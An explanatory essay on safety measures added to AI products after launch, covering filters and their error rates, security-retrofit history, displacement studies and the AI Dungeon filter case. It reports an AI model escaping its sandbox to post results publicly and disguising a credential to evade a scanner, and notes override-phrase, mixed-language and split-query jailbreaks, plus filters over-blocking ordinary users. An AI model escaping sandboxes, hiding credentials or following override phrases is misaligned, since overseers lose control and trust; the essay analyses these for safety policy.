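# Safety Requirements Added to AI Products After Launch: What Happened, and What It Implies for Autonomous Agents

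## What it means to add a safety requirement after launch

A late measure is a safety requirement that a company adds to an AI product after people have begun using it. For example, a chatbot maker might start checking users' ages a year after release, or the owner of an image generator might block prompts that worked the week before. Some late measures are unavoidable. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why testing before release cannot find everything. Some dangers appear only once a product interacts with real users and other software, and a product can gain abilities after release, for instance when outsiders connect a chatbot to new tools.

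Adding a safety requirement after launch raises the standard a product must meet, whereas a bug fix brings the product back to a standard its maker had already set. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot to the tests it runs on every future model, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That addition counts as a new safety requirement. Closing a newly found gap in an existing ban is a bug fix, though the distinction is less clear when the fix also blocks things the ban never covered.

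Safeguards present at release, even very restrictive ones, differ from those added later because users don't yet depend on the product. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists. But no biologist yet relied on the model for daily work. People come to depend on a product after launch, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more users adopt a model and use it for more sensitive purposes. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

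A company can add a safety requirement after launch only while it controls access to the product. Once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and most restrictions become unenforceable.

### Where a company can add a control

The deepest place to add a safety requirement is the model itself. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it responds differently. When the aim is to make it decline certain requests, this is called refusal training. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI had clinicians write ideal answers and rate the chatbot's replies. It estimates that the rate of replies falling short of its standard dropped by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. Retraining makes a model less likely to give an answer but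 doesn't remove the underlying ability, so an unusually worded request may still produce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which developers keep retraining against newly found tricks.

A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate program or model that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them, without changing the model itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in training, says such outside controls dominate commercial systems because they are cheap and companies can update them quickly. But in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past a pair of filters that checked questions and answers separately, because a disguised answer can look harmless without the question. Their replacement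 checks each answer together with its question.

Product limits restrict how people can use a product without judging content. A company can cap the number of messages per hour, reset a conversation after a set number of turns, reduce how much text the model can draw on, or switch a feature off. Because these limits do not try to recognise harm, they cannot misclassify anything, but they also affect every user.

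Access rules determine who may use the product. They include age checks, bans on particular accounts and lists of approved customers. Identity checks also help enforce other penalties. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes them in its example set of safeguards to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts.

Many products also run add-ons written by other people, known as plugins or skills. The marketplace owner can review an add-on before listing it, and can scan or remove add-ons already listed. However, an add-on's author may change the code after the owner approves it.

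Developers can also add controls to the actions of agents, which are AI systems that do things such as run commands or send messages. A permission prompt asks the user to approve the next action. An automatic check inspects the action and blocks certain kinds. A sandbox isolates the agent and limits which files, networks and accounts it can reach. Bengio and colleagues rate sandboxing as effective, though it prevents some tasks that require the agent to act directly on the world. They are more cautious about human approval because people tend to overtrust automated systems and cannot keep up with fast decisions.

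### Who demands the measure, and how much time that leaves

Pressure to make an AI product safer after launch usually comes from outside the company, but the company usually designs the fix, so the outside party mostly controls the deadline. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) coded the aftermath of 1,060 AI incidents. Regulators and other government bodies led 220 of the 357 investigations and imposed 101 of the 114 sets of penalties. Changes to a system's design followed only 112 incidents, and AI companies made nearly all of them.

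Those deadlines vary with the source of the demand. A supplier that owns the underlying model can insist on immediate change, as OpenAI did with the maker of the text game AI Dungeon in 2021. A regulator can order a company to stop immediately, as Italy's data protection authority did with the companion app Replika in 2023. Courts are slow, and few of the lawsuits that Xiao and colleagues recorded were resolved during their study. Bad press sets no formal deadline, but a company that wants the story to end has days to act. A company that acts voluntarily sets its own timetable, though usually under outside pressure. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI previewed 120 days of planned safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

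The time available limits which safeguards a company can add. In a few days it can disable a feature, cap its use or add a filter. Retraining can take longer, and OpenAI's drew on more than 170 clinicians over several months. Haste can also affect quality even when no outsider has set the deadline. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it hid one set of safeguards, covering requests about developing advanced language models, from the users they affected. Anthropic explained in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that visible safeguards attract probing and take time to make robust, while hidden ones could be narrower and ship sooner. It called this the wrong trade-off and made the safeguards visible.

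### Five questions to ask of every case

1. Did the measure stop the harm it targeted?
2. What harmless use did it block?
3. Did users find workarounds, meaning ways to get the restricted behaviour from the same product?
4. Was there displacement, meaning a move by users to a different, less restricted product?
5. Did the company reverse it?

The hardest thing to establish is whether the harm stopped. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report harm, how many people use the product, and how often each use causes harm. A safety requirement added after launch is meant to lower the last of these. If use doubles while incidents hold steady, harm per use has halved, even though the raw count is unchanged.

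Someone can get around almost any restriction, so it matters how much effort that takes. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring a safeguard by the hours people must spend to evade it. Cunningham and colleagues report such figures for attacks that defeated a filter across a whole set of test questions. The four attacks on the older system took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the only one found against its replacement took 100 hours. These figures go out of date because more people try to break a safeguard once the product is in wide use.

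A safety requirement can appear to succeed when it has only displaced the harm. If the users who wanted the restricted behaviour all leave for a competitor, the company's own statistics improve while the harm continues elsewhere. A company may reverse a measure because it failed, because the company found a better one, or simply because customers complained, so a reversal alone does not show whether the measure worked. Xiao and colleagues add that discontinued features sometimes reappear in modified form.

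### How a good filter can be wrong most of the time

The second question, about harmless use, depends on arithmetic involving a filter's two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, and the miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through.

A hypothetical filter catches 90% of harmful messages (a 10% miss rate) and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones (a 1% false positive rate). If it screens a million messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it stops 900 harmful messages and misses 100. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Only about 8% of the 10,890 messages it blocks are harmful.

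*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful messages the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When harm is rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is close to one, so false positives far outnumber the correct flags. The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and the total at a million messages.

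| Harmful messages | False positive rate | Harmful messages stopped | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 900 | about 500 | 64% |
| 8 in 100 | 1% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |

Catching more of the harmful messages barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. If the catch rate rises from 90% to 99%, the filter stops 90 more harmful messages, but only 9% of the messages it blocks are harmful.

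The invented rates are plausible. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and that 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, suggest psychosis or mania. Malicious requests may be far more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, puts them at roughly 8% of queries, the rate in the table's last row. The same filter's flags could therefore be correct 90% of the time for one kind of harm but only 1% of the time for another.

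Filters can achieve low false positive rates, at least on a narrow subject. The filter that Cunningham and colleagues built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Filters that monitor agents need more improvement. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an agent. When 2% of runs were attacks, one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% were attacks, about 4 in 1,000 of its alerts would be right. Its alerts were right 4% of the time when the harmless runs resembled attacks, compared with 12% when the harmless runs were ordinary. An average rate therefore hides the fact that people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse get far more than their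 share of the blocks.

A company can reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other by moving the point at which the filter triggers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a deliberate "safety margin", which blocks some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. How wide a margin users will tolerate depends on what a block does to them. Showing a helpline number to eleven people who did not need it seems acceptable if it also reaches one who did, but banning eleven innocent accounts would not be. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a first check that takes little compute sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one, so an exchange wrongly flagged at the first stage uses some extra computing time without the user noticing.

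### Why failures dominate the record

Most of what outsiders know about safety measures added after launch comes from news reports and databases built on them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 entries in one of the largest of these, the AI Incident Database. Its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have one recorded. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of 9,705 news articles. The researchers could extract no corrective action from about three in ten of those articles.

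Mengesha and colleagues warn that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single reportable event, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes of incidents involving children. The press is also more likely to report that a filter blocked a novelist's manuscript than that it prevented a harmful exchange. Aviation partly avoids this problem because pilots and others can report near misses in confidence, but *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) finds no equally standardised practice in content moderation.

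Successes are reported occasionally, mostly in announcements by the companies that made the changes. OpenAI, for example, reported that after a 2026 update for recognising risk across conversations, everyday chats stayed broadly comparable and users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference either way. An update that users cannot detect generates no complaints and little coverage, and companies have an incentive to publish good figures and withhold poor ones. Documented cases can show how a late measure fails and whom it hurts, but not how often such measures fail, because nobody has counted the ones that worked unnoticed.

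## Three views of what late safety measures can achieve

People who argue about late safety measures mostly defend one of three claims. Security engineers have long held that protection added to a finished system stays weak. Many who build AI products reply that nobody can know what needs protecting until people use the product. Critics of restrictions expect late limits to mainly affect people who were doing nothing wrong, while those intent on misuse go elsewhere. All three claims can be true of the same measure, but they lead to different expectations about any given case.

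### Safety added late stays weak

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Sharing would save money, but it would put secret files on machines that uncleared people could program. The Air Force had a panel of experts study the problem. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), said that unless designers build security into a system from the start, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

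The designers of existing systems had assumed that users meant well, so their controls caught accidents. A hostile user who is allowed to write programs needs only one route that the designers overlooked. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a single checkpoint that examines every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program. It must be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough to test completely. One Honeywell operating system failed all three requirements. It suspended its memory checks while doing work on a user's behalf, it contained at least 200,000 instructions, and testers had broken into it several times.

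Fixing faults one at a time can't produce such a checkpoint, and the owner still doesn't know how many faults remain. Anderson describes a large system whose user and manufacturer made more than 250 changes after testers broke into it. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years, but a second break-in took less than one person-week. The panel also estimated what each level of repair would cost and what an attacker would then have to spend.

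| Approach | Cost to the defender, per system | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuild selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild everything | $10 million | blocked |

By these estimates, patching costs the defender $100 for every dollar it adds to the attacker's costs, while rebuilding selected parts costs between $6 and $26. The last row deserves the least trust because the panel was asking for money to develop a new design, and nobody had yet built what that row describes. The row above it matters more for AI products. Anderson called patching futile for the Air Force's purposes, but he recommended finding out whether rebuilding the weakest parts of systems already in use would be worth the money. On his account, late work can be worth doing if it replaces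 a flawed underlying design instead of only patching known flaws.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse everything that nobody has expressly permitted. If the designers of such a system make a mistake, a legitimate user gets locked out and complains, so the mistake is noticed. If a system instead allows everything apart from a list of exceptions, a mistake lets someone through and may go unnoticed. A general-purpose chatbot allows requests by default, and a late safety measure usually adds one more exception to the list. Reversing the default after launch would mean refusing most of what people already use the product for.

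Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, apply this tradition to language models. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety training therefore comes after the model has learned nearly everything else.

Their argument starts from the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data. The developer's standing instructions and the user's message reach the model as one run of text, and the model cannot reliably treat one part as commands and the rest as material to work on. In older software, an attacker can similarly place data in memory that the computer then runs as code. Researchers spent decades trying to secure C and C++ programs against this, yet memory errors still account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Switching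 to languages that rule out such errors worked, but language models have no equivalent yet. For 22 months, until July 2024, a stock phrase telling OpenAI's best models to disregard earlier instructions could override whatever a developer had told them.

Attacks also take less work than defences. A new attack is just a new piece of text, which hobbyists can write and other models can generate, while a defence takes research and retraining. A defender who has to do more work than the attacker in every round can't stay ahead for long. Williams-King and colleagues cite a comparison of nine attack methods with four defences, which found the defences "generally ineffective".

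Developers patch each attack individually, so similar attacks remain possible. In one example, a model refused to answer a question about a crime when asked in English or in Japanese, but answered when the request combined the two languages. Williams-King and colleagues suspect that its safety training had covered each language separately but never the combination.

Williams-King and colleagues compare the problem of securing language models to internet routing. Independent networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, but the protocol doesn't check that these announcements are true. A network can therefore claim addresses it doesn't own and divert or discard the traffic. Replacing the protocol would be very expensive, so the remaining option is to build something secure on top of it. They predict that attackers will keep winning against language models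 until developers find defences with a firmer basis.

One problem with applying the comparison to measures added after launch is that it concerns measures added late in training. Developers do most safety fine-tuning before they release a model, so if the argument is right, it counts just as much against the safeguards a chatbot has on its first day. It gives no reason to expect refusal training in month ten to be weaker than refusal training at launch.

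Control over the system also differs. Thousands of separate organisations run internet routing and none can upgrade the others, whereas a company that serves a model from its own computers can replace it for every user overnight. Quick distribution shortens the time each attack works, though it doesn't improve the patch itself. The internet is also a rather encouraging example. People bank and shop over it because encryption, added on top, stops a network that diverts their traffic from reading it. Williams-King and colleagues concede that developers can sometimes retrofit safety by putting an insecure system inside a controlled layer, such as a sandbox around an agent.

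The computer security tradition also assumes an attacker, but many late measures don't have to stop one. Anderson thought that well-understood techniques could largely deal with accidents and carelessness, and was pessimistic only about malicious users. Someone in distress who opens ChatGPT at night isn't trying to defeat its safeguards. The fall in poor replies after OpenAI's October 2025 retraining helps that person, even if a determined adversary could still get a bad answer. Reducing the rate of most consumer harms is worthwhile, although one breach may lose everything when military secrets are at stake.

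Defenders can make attacks harder, at least on the narrow subject of weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' newer filter took far longer to defeat than its predecessor.

The best reply to the pessimists is that the secure redesign they propose isn't yet available. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and that even systems designed with security as an important goal had let intruders through. Williams-King and colleagues hope for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, but they concede that human intentions, which such guarantees seem to need, are hard to formalize. For now, a company has to compare a weak late measure with no measure or with withdrawing the product.

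### Safety can only be learned after release

One can believe in late safety measures without being optimistic about patches. In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, Grossman (2026) accepts that designing for security from the start is reasonable advice, but argues that it can never be enough, because designers can't defend against techniques that nobody has discovered. He cites the history of software attacks. Designers of the underlying technologies did not anticipate SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary web form, or buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Researchers and attackers worked these out later, often after millions of people had adopted the software, so on this account the designers weren't careless.

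Grossman also argues that money a defender spends on a theoretical risk is unavailable for stopping the attacks that cause losses. Attackers show which weaknesses matter by repeatedly exploiting them. He therefore wants defenders to monitor and restrict the places where an AI system can take actions, read sensitive data or trigger other systems, and to adapt quickly to what they see.

OpenAI has its own version of this view, called iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what happens with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on the company's current expectation that progress will be continuous, with each system similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. On that assumption, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress instead came in one sudden leap,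 the right approach would be extreme caution with every system along the way, which is how OpenAI says it reasoned in 2019 when it held back its text generator GPT-2.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a new example. Staff had begun using a model that can work on a problem for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post some results only to an internal channel. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted them on a public site, as the benchmark's instructions required. In another case it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Many of the individual steps looked acceptable, and the problem was clear only from the whole sequence.

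OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews everything the model does during a task and can interrupt it. When engineers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

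Both advocates have a commercial interest in the argument. Grossman runs a security company, Root Evidence, and his essay ends by offering a preview of one of its products. OpenAI earns money from the models whose release it defends. Neither fact refutes the argument, which also has supporters with less to gain. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted security built into the design, but they also thought that the first protection systems would be clumsy and that people would have to use them before anyone could propose better ones.

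But OpenAI's example doesn't justify a policy of public release. The company learned its lessons from limited, monitored use by its own staff, which it could stop at once. Someone can agree that no fixed set of tests will catch everything and still conclude that the trial should be as small as possible. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it expects it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

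How small a trial can be depends on the harm. A few dozen engineers may be enough to discover that a model can break out of its sandbox, but rare harms take larger trials to detect. If signs of psychosis or mania appear in 1 in 10,000 messages, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a trial of 1,000 messages has only about a 10% chance of including even one. Growing dependence on a chatbot may take months to appear in any user. The case for learning from public use is strongest for harms that are rare or slow to appear, which a company might also prefer not to look for.

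Pausing a system doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries in the benchmark cite it. This hurt nobody because the method was only a better way to train a small language model, but the same delay would have mattered a great deal if the posting had contained a stolen password or a dangerous recipe.

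Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history (Fortune, 2025). He also objected to where its statement places the burden of proof, arguing that it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a company can learn about dangers only by releasing a model, it will seldom have such evidence beforehand, and the lack of evidence starts to count as a reason to release.

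Grossman's history is also open to question. Several of the attacks on his list, including buffer overflows, heap overflows and use-after-free errors, belong to one family of memory errors that safer programming languages prevent. SQL injection works because a program mixes data with commands, and programmers largely stopped it by keeping the two apart. Designers could block these attacks by removing the underlying weaknesses, without foreseeing each attack. Saltzer and Schroeder's similar rule of "least privilege" gives each program only the access its job requires, which limits the damage whatever technique an attacker invents. A company could follow Grossman's own advice to constrain the places where AI can act before launching a product.

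A weaker version of his argument holds. Some security will always come late, but we can infer little from that about how well it will work or how much of it a company could have added earlier.

### Why both sides cite the same dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design and use would have been easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. When the damage became obvious,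 whole societies already depended on driving.

Those who think late safety stays weak rely on the second half of this argument, that products are hard to change once their problems are known. Those who think safety can only come from experience rely on the first half, that the problems are hard to know about early. Each side tends to leave out the other half. If a company says it could not have known about a problem earlier, it should also expect change to be difficult now. Critics who say it should have acted earlier need to explain what it could have known at the time.

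Collingridge thought that attempts to predict harms would mostly fail, so he looked for decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to discover, and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that this favours options with low fixed costs and keeping several alternatives available. Competition works against this, because rivals concentrate on perfecting the same product and neglect the alternatives. For an AI company, easy correction would mean keeping the model on its own servers, measuring harm from the first day, and perhaps holding back a feature that users will find hard to give up.

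Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Correctability costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. He also thinks that ignorance is usually a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908. Similarly, the maker of the first popular companion chatbot had few precedents, but a company launching one in 2026 can read about what happened to the earlier ones, and each case makes it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

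History also suggests that late safety controls often work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up, and then made real progress. In the United States, estimated yearly deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, as tighter controls took effect on an industry more than a century old.

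The article is less hopeful about some kinds of risk. Cleaning up coal was manageable because scientists understood how pollutants spread and do harm, even when the technology was new. Risks have proved harder to manage when the mechanism of harm is itself new, when they depend heavily on how people respond, or when the technology has broad and poorly defined abilities. Emotional reliance on a chatbot depends on how people respond to it, and a general-purpose AI model has abilities about as broad as those of any product on sale. Control has been easier where a limited number of competent organisations run the technology, as with nuclear plants. This favours AI, because a handful of companies run the leading models.

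*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts catching up late as success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Polluted air can become cleaner again, but a later update can't help a person who has died after a harmful conversation.

### Late restrictions burden ordinary users and move the rest

On one view, late safety measures are not worth imposing, even if they are unavoidable and work against the behaviour they target, because they most affect the people there was least reason to stop. When harmful use is rare, even an accurate filter blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. People with a strong reason to misuse the product will look for a workaround or another product, while ordinary users put up with the restriction or give up.

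The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a version of this argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), although they were writing about model safeguards in general, not only those added late. A request for a persuasive business email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The harmful part of a phishing message is usually the link or the attachment, which may never pass through the model. Training the model to refuse would therefore greatly inconvenience honest users and barely hinder fraudsters. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence elsewhere, such as in programs that scan incoming email.

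The Air Force had already incurred costs of this kind. Since it couldn't make its shared computers secure, it restricted how people used them. It bought separate machines for separate jobs, ran secret work at night with the terminals disconnected, and cleared every user to the level of the most secret file. Anderson estimated that such practices raised the cost of a typical system by about 40%, or roughly $100 million a year in all. People doing their jobs bore almost all of that cost. These are rough figures from a panel arguing for a better approach, but they show how a restriction can be costly without misclassifying anyone.

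Late measures create a problem that restrictions at launch don't, because they take away something people already use. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple case in which the owner of a file withdraws permission while someone else is working on it. Letting that person finish may expose sensitive information, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work. A company that removes a behaviour from its chatbot faces the same choice with many more people.

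The best evidence on whether restrictions merely move harm elsewhere comes from social media, where researchers can count what people post before and after a ban. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to anti-Black racism. It used lists of hateful terms typical of the two forums to measure hate speech in more than 100 million posts and comments. After the ban, more of the forums' users than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Many moved to other Reddit forums, but hate speech in those forums did not rise significantly.

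That is strong evidence against the view that restrictions achieve nothing. It doesn't settle whether they just move the behaviour elsewhere, because the researchers measured behaviour on Reddit and some of the missing users had gone to other sites.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that set up their own websites when Reddit acted against them. These were r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both shrank, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the language of the former r/The_Donald users showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than it had on Reddit. The researchers did not find this pattern among former r/Incels users, so it is a risk of such measures rather than a general rule.

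In these cases, displacement was real but only partial. Most of the people a ban affects don't follow the restricted activity when it moves elsewhere, and the drop in newcomers may matter more in the long run than the loss of existing members. Whether total harm falls depends on the kind of harm. A smaller community is a clear improvement if harm grows with the number of people taking part, as everyday abuse does, but a smaller and angrier one may not be if a few extreme members do most of the damage.

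The results apply only partly to AI products. Someone who leaves Reddit loses an audience, but a chatbot user needs nobody else and can switch products in minutes or run a downloaded model at home, which should make displacement easier. Forum members can also push one another towards more extreme views, which has no obvious parallel among separate chatbot users. The effect on newcomers seems more likely to carry over, because someone who has never heard of the restricted behaviour is unlikely to look for it.

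The argument about determined users also doesn't apply to many harmful uses. Some people misuse a product because it is available and free to try. Grossman compares security to the way banks deal with robbery, by making it not worth the risk rather than by turning each branch into a fortress. A modest obstacle may deter a teenager from making a fake nude image of a classmate, even if it doesn't stop a professional blackmailer. People who gradually become dependent on a companion app were not seeking harm, so they have no particular reason to search for a more dangerous replacement.

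### Where the views part

The disagreements depend on facts that particular cases can provide. On accuracy, critics of restrictions expect them to keep burdening harmless users, because harmful requests will stay rare and ordinary ones will keep resembling them. Defenders of learning after release expect error rates to fall as companies adjust their checks based on real use. OpenAI says it deliberately made its new monitor conservative at first and has since been reducing needless interruptions.

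Workarounds test the security engineers' pessimism more directly. If the engineers are right, each patch is followed by another easy attack, and the effort needed to get past a safeguard hardly changes. If companies learn, that effort should rise with each version and stay higher even after thousands of people have tried to break the safeguard.

Critics of restrictions have the most to prove about loss and displacement. They need to show that users lost something of value, which is often easy. They also need to show that people who wanted the harmful behaviour found it elsewhere in similar numbers, which the Reddit studies suggest is less common than people assume. Companies can count the customers who leave, but they rarely know what those customers do next.

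The three camps largely agree on where to put a control. Anderson wanted a small checkpoint outside the programs it governs. Grossman would watch the points where an AI system acts or reads sensitive data, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. None of them would rely mainly on refusal training. They might still disagree about a chatbot whose words are themselves harmful, because there is no later action to check.

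Some of these arguments are stronger for agents, and others are weaker. An agent reads web pages and messages written by strangers, so the lack of a boundary between instructions and data exposes it to attack by people other than its users. But an agent can act only through something like a file system, a network connection or a payment service, where a checkpoint fits far better than in a conversation. Learning from experience is riskier with agents, because an agent can delete files or send money before anyone has learned to prevent it. Mistaken checks can also burden ordinary users more, since wrongly stopping an agent can leave a job unfinished after hours of running, while a chatbot's mistaken refusal wastes one question.

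## Whether filters added late can tell harmful use from ordinary use

Critics of late restrictions expect filters to keep blocking ordinary users, while defenders of learning after release expect such mistakes to become less common with practice. The owner of the text game AI Dungeon added a filter in a hurry in 2021, and the results mostly support the critics. Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 filters work much better on narrow subjects, though the company had far longer to build them.

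### AI Dungeon's rushed filter

Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. From July 2020 the game used OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Many players used that freedom to write erotica. One player who had found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game analysed 188,000 stories from April 2021 and found that about 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit.

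Some AI Dungeon stories showed children in sexual situations. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed this in April 2021 and that it asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it was the one to approach OpenAI, after noticing players publishing such stories in early 2021. In both accounts OpenAI then set the terms. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked ordinary sex scenes and fantasy violence, or build its own on a very short deadline. It built its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

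Latitude switched the filter on without warning on 26 April. Players started getting an error message mid-story and had to guess why until the company explained the next day, Utah Business reported. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle triggered the filter after a swear word. The filter also stopped the same player, writing as a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of stories that the filter should have stopped but didn't.

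Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes this first filter as a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms. Such a list can detect an age next to a suggestive word, but it can't distinguish a person's age from a laptop's. Latitude had also promised to keep allowing sexual stories about adults, so the filter had to separate forbidden stories from permitted ones that might differ only in a character's age, which a story may never state. Nearly a third of stories were sexually explicit, so a lot of permitted writing closely resembled what the filter had to block.

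The filter's mistakes did more damage because Latitude attached penalties to them. The first version automatically banned AI Dungeon players, and Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were wrong. Some players had not written the offending text. Members of the community found unsafe material in the stories that Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then discovered that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe material too. The game could therefore introduce a forbidden scene that got the player banned. A filter that reads a story written jointly by a person and a model can detect harmful text without establishing who is responsible for it, so a detection may justify blocking the text but is weak grounds for banning an account.

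Latitude's staff also read flagged stories, including private ones, partly to find the filter's mistakes. Vice reported that the company told players a reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked wrong, but might read the player's other stories if it looked right. This meant an innocent story could be blocked and then read by a stranger, in the same week that players learned of the security flaw.

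### What Latitude changed, and who left

In August 2021, Latitude and OpenAI agreed to change what happened when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter. The game now passed the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping, Techdirt reports. Those models responded more slowly, so a false positive only slowed the game. Latitude stopped reading private stories the same month and later changed its main AI supplier.

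AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* sets out the current policy, which goes further. Latitude doesn't moderate unpublished single-player stories and restricts only what the model writes. The game drafts several continuations for each turn and shows one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player sees an explanation and ways to continue, with no penalty or human review. Published stories must follow community rules.

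So Latitude lifted the bans and stopped reading private stories, but it continued to prohibit content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude says that players now rarely have trouble with AI Dungeon's filters. That seems plausible, since players never see the drafts that the filters wrongly discard. But it isn't evidence of how often the filters miss prohibited content, because players who get such content past them have no reason to complain.

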